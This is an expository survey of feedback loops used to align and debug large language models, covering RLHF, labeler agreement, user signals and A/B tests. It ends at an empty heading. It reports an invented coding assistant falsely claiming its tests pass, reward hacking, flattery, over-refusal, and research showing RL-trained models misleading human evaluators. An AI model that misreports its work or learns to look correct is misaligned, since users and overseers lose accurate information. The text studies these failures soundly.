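# Feedback loops for aligning and debugging large language models

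## What feedback on a language model is, and the loop it forms

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Feedback on such a model is any judgment of its outputs, such as a contractor's choice between two answers, a user's thumbs-down, a score from a second model, or a failed unit test. Developers collect feedback for alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend without side effects such as deception. They use some of the feedback to train the model, and engineers use some to find out why a model misbehaved. These two uses often require different information from the same record.

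### From a pretrained model to an assistant

Developers first pretrain a language model by running a very large body of text through the network and adjusting its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The resulting base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both. Predicting a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) of OpenAI pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced the InstructGPT models. Developers try to train the model for the second objective in post-training, where most feedback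 enters.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example outputs. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment, and the example output is a courteous reply with a draft apology. The feedback at this stage consists of what the writer wrote and which examples the developer kept, and nobody scores anything. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and assembled examples for roughly 13,000 prompts.

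*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the limits of imitation. Good examples are expensive, and a fixed set of them does not adapt as preferences change. For qualities such as tone or creativity, no single response is correct. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses such comparisons. It trains a model to produce highly scored outputs more often and poorly scored ones less often. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as choosing outputs, and they call one complete output a rollout. If the model can use tools, the rollout is the whole sequence of its actions. The score for a rollout is a reward signal, and whatever assigns the score is a grader. People work too slowly to grade every rollout that RL needs, so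 OpenAI's researchers trained a reward model, a second network that predicts how well people would judge an output. They trained it on rankings by contractors, who each time ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, each of which records the better of two outputs for one prompt. In the last step, the policy responded to 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored the responses, and the RL algorithm adjusted the policy.

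The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of the first group. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, not to human values in general.

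### An assistant that did not run the tests

In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a function that misreads dates and then run the project's tests. The assistant edits the function. It then reports, "I fixed the date parser and ran the test suite. All 42 tests pass." The session log, which records every command the assistant issued, contains no test command. The repair may well be correct, but the claim about the tests is false, and a programmer who relies on it will leave the repair untested.

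Feedback on this session can serve as a training signal. If a grader gives the rollout a low score, RL makes similar rollouts less likely. A score alone is enough for this, but it doesn't show which feature of the rollout led to the low score. It could have been the false sentence, the edit itself or the length of the message, and telling these apart would require many scored rollouts.

To diagnose a failure, an engineer needs to know what went wrong, how often and why. This includes whether the false sentence turns up in one session out of fifty or one out of five thousand, whether it appears mainly where the test suite is slow, whether it started with the latest version of the model, and whether the grader used in training ever saw the log. A low score answers none of these questions. The engineer can learn what went wrong from a written comment, such as "it never ran the tests", and use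 the log to count how often it happens.

*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, offers some evidence on how the forms of feedback differ. It used a dataset with binary choices, numerical scores and written comments on the same outputs to measure how much each contributed to recovering the annotators' overall preference. The binary choices carried most of the information, and the scores and comments added only a little. This is partly because of the set-up, since a binary choice is already close to an overall preference. The more useful finding for debugging is that the comments helped to explain how strong a preference was and why annotators disagreed. The survey recommends binary labels for broad training and language for targeted improvement, which seems right but incomplete.

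### Why it is a loop

Developers sample outputs from the current model, have graders judge them, train on the judgments, test the resulting model and release it if it passes. They then observe the model in use, diagnose any failures and repair them, perhaps by changing the training data or a reward signal. The repaired model produces new outputs, which graders must also judge.

Feedback concerns the outputs of a particular model, and training on it changes the model, so a single round may not be enough, even though it would take less work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in programs trained to play Atari games from comparisons of short video clips. In one experiment, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, and the learned reward captured only part of the real goal. On Pong,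 a simple tennis game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The comparisons were generated from the game's true score, so human carelessness cannot explain the result. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. Ouyang and colleagues likewise described their comparison and RL steps as a cycle they could repeat indefinitely, although in practice most of their comparisons came from models that had only been through SFT.

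OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) illustrates the outer part of the loop by describing how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first evaluates a candidate model using fixed sets of test prompts, safety evaluations and hands-on trials by experienced staff. If the candidate does well, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving it to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the existing model. The company continues to monitor a model after release and can roll it back, as it did within days with an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

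A feedback loop can also carry errors from one round of training to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model's unusually frequent goblin metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful personality. The signal tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures, so they became more common in rollouts. Some of those rollouts then went into the SFT data for later training, where the model learned the habit again by imitation. The same could happen with the hypothetical assistant's false report that "all 42 tests pass". If a grader scores the report highly and the developer reuses high-scoring sessions as training examples, the next model will learn to imitate it.

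### Where judgments come from, and how they err

Paid people compare, score, correct or write outputs according to a developer's instructions, but their cost limits how many outputs they can cover. Users of a released model leave ratings and indirect feedback, such as a complaint in the next message. This feedback comes from real tasks, and the stream of such conversations is called production traffic. Grading models, which include reward models and general language models that follow a written list of criteria, can judge far more rollouts than people can, but their judgments may drift from what people meant. Automatic tests, or verifiers, are programs that check an output by running code or matching an answer, and they work only where a program can establish correctness. The 2026 survey of complex feedback sorts feedback sources in much the same way.

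All four can be wrong. Collecting more labels averages out random error (noise) but not systematic error (bias).

Suppose reviewers read the log of the invented session and judge whether the closing message is honest. They are in a hurry, and each independently gets one session in five wrong. A majority vote of five reviewers is then wrong about 6% of the time, and a majority vote of twenty-five is wrong less than once in a thousand. This kind of error is noise, and adding reviewers reduces it. Now suppose the reviewers see only the closing message. The false claim "All 42 tests pass" reads just like a true one, so all five reviewers approve it, and two thousand would too. This kind of error is bias, and the reviewers' agreement would make their wrong verdict look reliable.

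*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of biased feedback. An earlier Anthropic assistant often refused controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. More labels from the same people under the same instructions would presumably have produced more evasion.

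The rate at which people disagree does not separate slips from real differences of opinion about what makes an answer good. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the remaining 27% must include some of both. Because opinions differ, Liu and colleagues treat human feedback as subjective and varied as well as noisy. To allow for slips, Christiano and colleagues built into their reward model a 10% chance that a person answered at random, because people make some mistakes even when the difference between two clips is obvious.

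### From human comparisons to mixtures of signals

In the 2017 work, which involved no language model, people compared clips of one or two seconds, and a reward learned from their comparisons replaced human feedback on more than 99% of the program's interactions with its environment. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In 2022, InstructGPT used the method to train a language model to follow general written instructions. Later that year, Bai and colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness with the judgments of a language model that followed about ten written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness. For mathematics and programming, researchers then turned to answers that a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking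 function replaces the reward model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed how much rewarding checkable answers can improve a model. The researchers skipped SFT and rewarded a base model only for correct final answers and a prescribed format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. By September of that year, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) described the approach as a leading way to improve models at mathematics and code, but argued that reported gains in reasoning should be treated as provisional until researchers add better controls.

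DeepSeek's first model also mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at tasks such as writing, so the company trained a second one using several feedback signals. In the last RL stage, the reward combined rule-based scores for reasoning tasks, reward-model scores for general requests, and a score for the share of words in the intended language. The language score slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. The researchers used the reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

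OpenAI's 2025 account describes a similar practice for ChatGPT. After SFT on responses written by people or by existing models, RL uses signals about whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published rules for model behavior, and liked by users. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the resulting model, but the post does not give the weights. OpenAI acknowledges that each signal "has its quirks." A year later, it still described model behavior as "shaped by many small incentives." For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reward signals, and replaced the mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher's predictions on outputs the model itself generated.

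Combining different kinds of feedback into one reward makes a failure like the one in the invented example harder to see in the scores. Suppose the assistant's reward is the sum of two parts, one for code that passes a hidden set of tests and one for a closing message that readers like. If the repair is correct, the false sentence about the tests doesn't lower the first part and may well raise the second, and with it the total.

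## Collecting judgments from people

To collect human judgments, a developer has to choose prompts, sample model outputs, write instructions, recruit and test labelers, collect their labels, measure how much they agree, and resolve disagreements. Mistakes in the first few steps do the most damage because collecting more labels cannot fix them.

### The procedure

People can only judge the behavior that the prompts elicit. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public collections of more than 10,000 preference pairs each, took most of their prompts from real user requests. Real requests reflect what people commonly ask for, so a failure that occurs once in a thousand sessions will rarely appear among them. A developer who cares about that failure has to write prompts that provoke it.

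Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformal Feedback Alignment* that a comparison between two unreliable answers carries little information, however good the judge. When they gave such pairs less weight in training, scores rose by 0.3 to 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. They designed their method for labels from models, and GPT-4o did the final scoring, so the result is only suggestive for human labels.

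Labeling instructions define what "better" means. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, participants compared two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". The instructions asked which answer they would prefer to receive and avoided hinting that more personalized answers were better. With such a hint, the labels would have partly measured how closely participants followed it.

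When developers recruit annotators, they decide whose judgment counts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared pools of annotators and found large differences in how the pools labeled individual items. Ranking only a few models can hide these differences, so two pools may pick the same best model but produce quite different training data.

Researchers mix in questions with known answers to catch inattentive labelers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a scale up to 5. Some pairs were identical, and annotators gave these the expected 5 in 46 of 48 cases. When they saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed, they gave the same overall similarity rating in 16 of 24 cases. The memory study discarded 151 of its 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behavior.

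Labelers can also hand the work to a chatbot. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) reports that people used outside help, as measured by pasted text, twice as often when an AI rather than a person would assess their writing. The study did not involve labeling, but a developer who leaves quality control to a model may be paying people for opinions they pasted from a chatbot.

### What a rating, a pair, a critique and an edit convey

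A rating places one output on a scale, so it can show that two outputs are both bad. But people use scales differently, and what one person means by a "3" changes over time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found that human ratings were more consistent within a side-by-side comparison than across separate tasks.

Preference pairs avoid the need for a rating scale, but Liu and colleagues point out that pairs reveal only differences in quality. Raising every answer's score by the same amount leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a thousand pairs can produce a clear ranking even when all the answers are poor.

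A well-written critique shows the developer what was wrong with an output. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators critiqued model-written video captions, and a model used the critiques to write the final captions. A critique that invented a mistake, missed one or didn't explain the fix would have led to a bad caption, so annotators had a reason to be accurate, complete and constructive. Critiques are harder to judge than the corrections that follow from them. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three doctoral students compared critiques of 200 responses and also compared the revised responses. Any two students agreed on 58.5% to 63% of the critique comparisons and 73.5% to 79.5% of the revision comparisons.

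An edit shows exactly what the labeler would change and gives the model an example to imitate. But it doesn't include the reason for the change, and a labeler in a hurry may correct the wording without fixing the deeper fault.

In the invented coding session, a reviewer could change the closing message to "I have not run the tests". This edit provides an honest message, but only someone who knows the log could explain why it is better.

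### What labels cost

Pay varies with expertise. *AI Trainer Salary*, a page by Mercor, a company that recruits such workers, draws on job-site listings to put the average at $31 an hour in early 2026, with the lowest-paid quarter at about $18.50 to $21 and the best-paid tenth above $100. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor claims an average of $86 an hour for its own experts, who grade tasks such as financial memos and legal briefs. Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what Mercor's customers spend, so an hour that pays the expert $86 would cost the customer roughly $123 to $143. All of these figures are vendor claims or outside estimates and are suitable only for budgeting.

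Time per label varies far more than pay per hour. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates marked model answers right or wrong, producing 10,800 labels in total. Each worked about six hours for a $75 gift card, which comes to six seconds and two cents per label. The contractors in the OpenAI study took a median of about fifty minutes to write a critique of one piece of code. At $86 an hour, a critique would cost $72 in pay alone, more than three thousand times the cost of a student's label.

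### Measuring agreement

Two labelers who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs, so raw agreement flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two labelers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

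OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each labeler picked the first answer half the time, chance agreement would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa would be (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46.

We can use the same figure to estimate how often a labeler is right if we also assume that each pair has one correct answer and that labelers' errors are independent. Two labelers who are each right with probability a agree when both are right or both are wrong, so a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73, which gives a ≈ 0.84. The first assumption is doubtful for questions of taste, which may have no correct answer, and the second is doubtful for hard questions, where labelers tend to make the same mistakes.

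Kappa is most useful when one label is rare. If two reviewers each mark 10% of sessions as dishonest and agree on 85% of sessions, kappa is only 0.17, because they would agree on 82% by chance. Both reviewers flag only 2.5% of sessions, so most of their agreement is on sessions that neither flagged.

The treatment of ties can also change measured agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, two annotators gave the same verdict only 44% of the time but gave opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. Many of the disagreements were between a preference and a tie. For ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes a two-step disagreement more than a one-step one. With quadratic weights, kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both low.

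Averages can be very stable even when people agree little on single items. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97. This means that another sample of labels from the same people would give the same result, but it doesn't rule out a prejudice they all share.

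### What extra votes buy

If each labeler is right 75% of the time and errors are independent, the majority vote of three labelers is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.84. With five labelers, the probability is about 0.90. Going from one labeler to three adds about nine percentage points, and going from three to five adds about five more for the same additional cost.

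Voting helps little when labelers share many of their errors. If a persuasive falsehood fools every labeler on one item in five, and each labeler is independently right about 94% of the time on the rest, each is still right 75% of the time overall, but voting can't raise accuracy above 80%.

| Labels per item | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors on a fifth of items |
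|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 79% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% |
| 7 | 93% | 80% |

Two of these labelers agree on about 63% of two-choice items when their errors are independent, and on about 91% with the shared errors. A developer who looked only at agreement would prefer the group with shared errors, although its majority is wrong more often.

### Careless error and real disagreement

Majority voting treats minority labels as mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on the individual labels behind MultiPref, where four people compared each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5. They called a pair diverging if labelers preferred opposite answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, as did 24% in HelpSteer2. Labelers had clear preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs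 and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Three of the researchers then read 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often several for one pair. Length was the most common, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Format came up in 20% and 32%, and ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%. Only 14% and 24% involved a mistake in one of the answers, which some labelers may have missed or thought minor. The researchers concluded that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than labeler error.

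Reading the pairs afterwards cannot establish this, though it is plausible. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a style explanation is available even where a labeler chose almost at random. A better test is to ask the same person again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The formula used above for two labelers gives the same rate for people who have a fixed preference but express it only 80% of the time. Two such people with identical tastes would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. The sample is small and the task unusual, but the result shows that much apparent disagreement between people could arise without any difference of opinion. Slight preferences were less stable, and the researchers used only the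 "much better" judgments when they tested models.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that, on complex questions of value, many labels express no real preference at all. It calls for developers to establish what the labels measure before they refine methods for combining them. Using experts does not solve the problem, because they disagree on subjective evaluations. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats this disagreement as part of what there is to learn, and warns that a majority vote can erase it.

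Researchers have long had a statistical method for the opposite case, in which some labelers are simply less reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply it to preference pairs in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each pair has a hidden true label: first answer, second answer or tie. For each labeler, they estimate a table of how often that person gives each label when each of the three is true. The algorithm starts with rough estimates of the true labels, uses them to estimate the tables, then uses the tables to improve the label estimates, and repeats until the estimates settle. A labeler's reliability score is the average of their probabilities of answering correctly for each of the three true labels. The researchers then drop the pairs estimated to be ties and train on the rest, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable labelers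 agree.

MultiPref's 227 labelers had a mean reliability of 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores came mainly from people who had labeled very few pairs, which is a reason not to dismiss anyone on the score alone. Compared with ordinary averaging, the share of pairs counted as ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on each dataset, using three training methods, and scored them on three benchmark measures. The new method did better than the uncorrected one in 32 of 36 comparisons, though mostly by a few points or less, and only 15 of the gains were statistically significant. In a typical case, Llama 3's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came with the training method SimPO. On HelpSteer2, uncorrected SimPO cut Llama 3's raw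 win rate on another benchmark from 31.6% to 12.3%. The correction raised it to 25.6%, still below the rate before preference training. HelpSteer2 does not identify its labelers either, so the researchers had to treat labels in the same position in each record as if they came from the same person.

Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has one true preference, but Zhang and colleagues found that disagreements in the same datasets were mostly differences of taste. Better estimation will not resolve this conflict. Huang and colleagues say the hidden label is a statistical summary, not a claim about the one correct answer, but under their model a careful person who always prefers short answers still looks unreliable if most others like long ones. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes both traditions, noting that reliability models have beaten majority votes on data from non-expert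 crowds, while disagreement on many subjective tasks is reproducible and therefore worth predicting.

The remedy for disagreement should depend on its cause. If a labeler fails catch items or contradicts earlier answers, the developer should discard or repeat the labels and perhaps retrain the labeler. If a prompt has two readings, the developer should change the prompt or the instructions, and a written rubric can help. If labelers understand the task and consistently want different things, collecting more votes only shows how many hold each view. The developer then has to choose a policy, such as a default length that users can change, or train on the full distribution of opinions. When people have no stable preference, a tie is the accurate label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that telling genuine variation from error remains difficult in practice, and recommends keeping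 every labeler's individual judgments. Keeping them costs almost nothing, and the developer can't run any of these checks later without them.

### When labelers make the same mistake

Some errors recur because people under time pressure judge by appearances. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites 2023 studies by Hosking et al., Sharma et al. and Kabir et al. as evidence that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The preference for length is both a shared bias and a matter of taste, because labelers as a group lean toward longer answers, yet Zhang et al. found length to be the most frequent source of disagreement between individuals.

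Wen and colleagues studied what happens when training exploits such weaknesses. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the reading task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RL against a reward model. One version of the reward model was learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they approximated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that people check programs in much the same way.

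The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired online and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RL.

After training, evaluators' approval rate rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on the reading task and by 14.3 on programming, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialized reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the increase. The trained model fabricated more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and its wrong programs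 were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators thought of. When the researchers rewarded true correctness, the model improved at the task and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than RL itself.

The most worrying result for anyone who relies on voting is that the overall error rate on the reading task with the specialized reward model rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. Evaluators were then right only 41.5% of the time, and when accuracy is below 50%, a majority vote lowers it further. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of three such evaluators would be right about 37% of the time.

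These models were small and are now several generations old, and three minutes is a short time for a 5,000-token passage, so the exact percentages should not be applied to current systems. But the mechanism requires only a gap between what is correct and what looks correct in the time available, and harder tasks tend to widen that gap.

### Giving labelers help

OpenAI tried to help labelers evaluate code by giving them written critiques. McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to quote part of an answer and explain what is wrong with it. Ordinary answers often contain no serious error, and labelers can't easily tell whether an obscure criticism is correct. So the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and record them. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should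 find. The researchers then followed the usual process of training a reward model on the rankings and using RL to train CriticGPT against it.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, and in more than 80% on code with inserted bugs. The model caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported more nonexistent ones. People who started from the model's draft comments, deleting some and occasionally adding others, wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model alone.

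The researchers also ran the critic over ChatGPT training data that a first labeler had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second labeler judged "flawless" answers that harshly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the critiques helped reviewers, because the critic had already selected suspicious answers. But that selection is itself useful to a developer who wants to find bad labels cheaply.

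McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained on the improved labels would write better code, because the experiment was too expensive. They warned that critics could introduce consistent errors, which could harm training more than scattered human errors. Their code samples were also short, unlike the multi-file projects that coding agents now handle.

Later work has concentrated on the first worry, that labelers will defer to the assistant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always go along with it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested different kinds of help with checking facts. An assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results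 and evidence led to more appropriate trust. In the same study, combining human and model ratings according to the model's confidence worked better than using either alone.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions from a low-confidence subset, some of them after seeing a model's top two answers. Seeing these answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. Another design gave people parts of the problem without showing them the model's answers. It avoided this sign of over-reliance but also lost the benefit of the model's help. On the questions the model had right, accuracy was 25.1 points lower than with the top two answers, and lower than with no help.

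On some tasks, the benefits of AI assistance clearly outweigh the harms. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied reviewers who check whether legal filings meet a list of requirements. The assistant alone did better than unassisted people on every requirement. Assisted reviewers caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from the mistakes they accepted. This does not resolve the problem found by Wen and colleagues, who studied outputs from a model trained to win human approval. An assistant trained similarly might well be persuasive in the same way.

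Developers can also use a model to choose what people review. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of judgments on agents' work, annotators saw only runs in which a judge model had flagged at least one error, and they assessed whether each flag was correct. This saves a great deal of reading, because reviewing an unflagged run means searching all of it for mistakes. Developers can learn how often the judge's flags are wrong this way, but not how many errors it misses in the unflagged runs. Those who use this method should also have people read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

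## Using feedback from the users of a deployed model

People who use a deployed model judge it on their own tasks, and they know what they wanted, whereas a contractor has to guess. User feedback also costs the developer almost nothing. But users don't have to give feedback and usually don't, while contractors judge whatever the developer assigns them.

### The signals

Users give explicit feedback when they deliberately judge an output, for example with a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is user behavior that the developer interprets as a judgment, such as deleting a suggested line of code.

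| Signal | What it measures | How sparse it is | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | How a user felt about one answer | Very sparse | People who never rate, and those who missed the error |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers a user prefers | Exists only where the product offers two answers | People who skip the choice or pick without reading |
| Edit | What the user had to change | Common for code and documents, rare in chat | People who copy the text and edit it elsewhere |
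| Accepted or rejected code | Whether a suggestion looked useful at a glance | Available for nearly every suggestion shown | Developers who turned suggestions off |
| Retry or rephrased request | That the first answer fell short | Fairly common in long conversations | People who settled for the first answer |
| Abandoned session | That the user stopped | Plentiful but ambiguous | Nobody, but satisfied users look the same as those who gave up |
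| Complaint | What went wrong, in the user's words | Uncommon | People who leave silently or trust a wrong answer |

The measured rate of user feedback depends on what counts as feedback. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 82% contained no explicit judgment of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 WildChat conversations themselves and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, which probably explains much of the difference. Praise was rare in both studies.

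Whether users accept suggested code depends on more than the quality of the code. In RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a coding assistant on user behavior, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats rejections within 0.3 seconds as blind dismissals, too fast to be a judgment of the code. Acceptance also varies with the past habits of the developer and the project, according to *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), and with when suggestions appear. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), developers accepted 18.4% of suggestions (427 of 2,319) before the researchers began using signs of the developer's current activity to hold some back, and 34.2%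 (486 of 1,422) afterwards.

A stricter measure is whether users keep the suggested code. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, 39% of the suggested lines appeared in participants' final files for the first task and 66% for the third. This takes longer to measure, and users can keep a line because they didn't check it.

All of these records raise questions of consent. WildChat gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversation logs. Meta used de-identified interactions under its terms of service for the training study described below, which is a weaker form of consent because few people read such terms. Text can still contain identifying details after names are removed, and code may contain passwords. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude using a tool that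 summarizes groups of similar conversations, and viewed no user's data without permission. Asking for consent can also change the sample, since people who know they are sharing their logs may keep private matters out of them.

### What ratings miss

In an invented example, a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are wrong, and users notice half of the errors. They give a thumbs-down to 4% of the errors they notice and a thumbs-up to 1% of all other answers.

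| Answers | Number | Thumbs-down | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,000 | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong, noticed | 500 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong, unnoticed | 500 | 0 | 5 |

Of the 115 ratings recorded, 20 (17%) are negative, although the true error rate is 10%. This gap is due to bias, so collecting a hundred times as many answers would still give 17%. If users gave a thumbs-up to 2% of the other answers instead of 1%, the negative share would fall to 9.5% even if the model didn't change.

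If the developer trains on these ratings, counting a thumbs-up as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and silence as 0, correct answers and unnoticed errors both receive an average reward of 0.01, while noticed errors receive −0.04. Hiding a noticed error can therefore raise the reward as much as fixing it, and fixing an error that users don't notice doesn't raise the reward at all. If the next model made the same 1,000 errors but users noticed only 250 of them, the negative share would drop from 17% to about 9%, which would look like a large improvement.

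The programmer probably won't notice that the coding assistant's report that "all 42 tests pass" is false. Reassured, they keep the edit and perhaps give a thumbs-up. If the date parser fails three weeks later, the complaint may never be added to the record of that session.

To estimate the true error rate, the developer can have people check a random sample of answers, whether or not users rated them. With 500 answers and accurate checkers, the estimate would usually fall within 2.6 percentage points of the true 10%. User ratings are still useful for finding failures, as in the invented record, where every thumbs-down marks a real error.

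### A/B tests

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the existing or the new version of a model. Both groups therefore contain a similar mix of people who rate often and people who never do, so a difference in their ratings is unlikely to come from who was in each group. The users who leave ratings may still not represent all users, and the developer can only detect effects on the measures they chose.

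GitHub runs such tests on new models for its Copilot coding assistant after offline tests and internal use. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's engineers, shows that the results can be hard to interpret. The engineers reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4% without changing the model, by no longer showing suggestions again after the developer had ignored them. When they later tested a new model together with changes to the interface, dismissals fell by 10.06%. That result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of measures tested, since testing many measures makes a chance finding more likely. The amount of accepted code that users kept, which dismissals don't measure, appeared to fall slightly, although this was not significant either.

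### GPT-4o in April 2025

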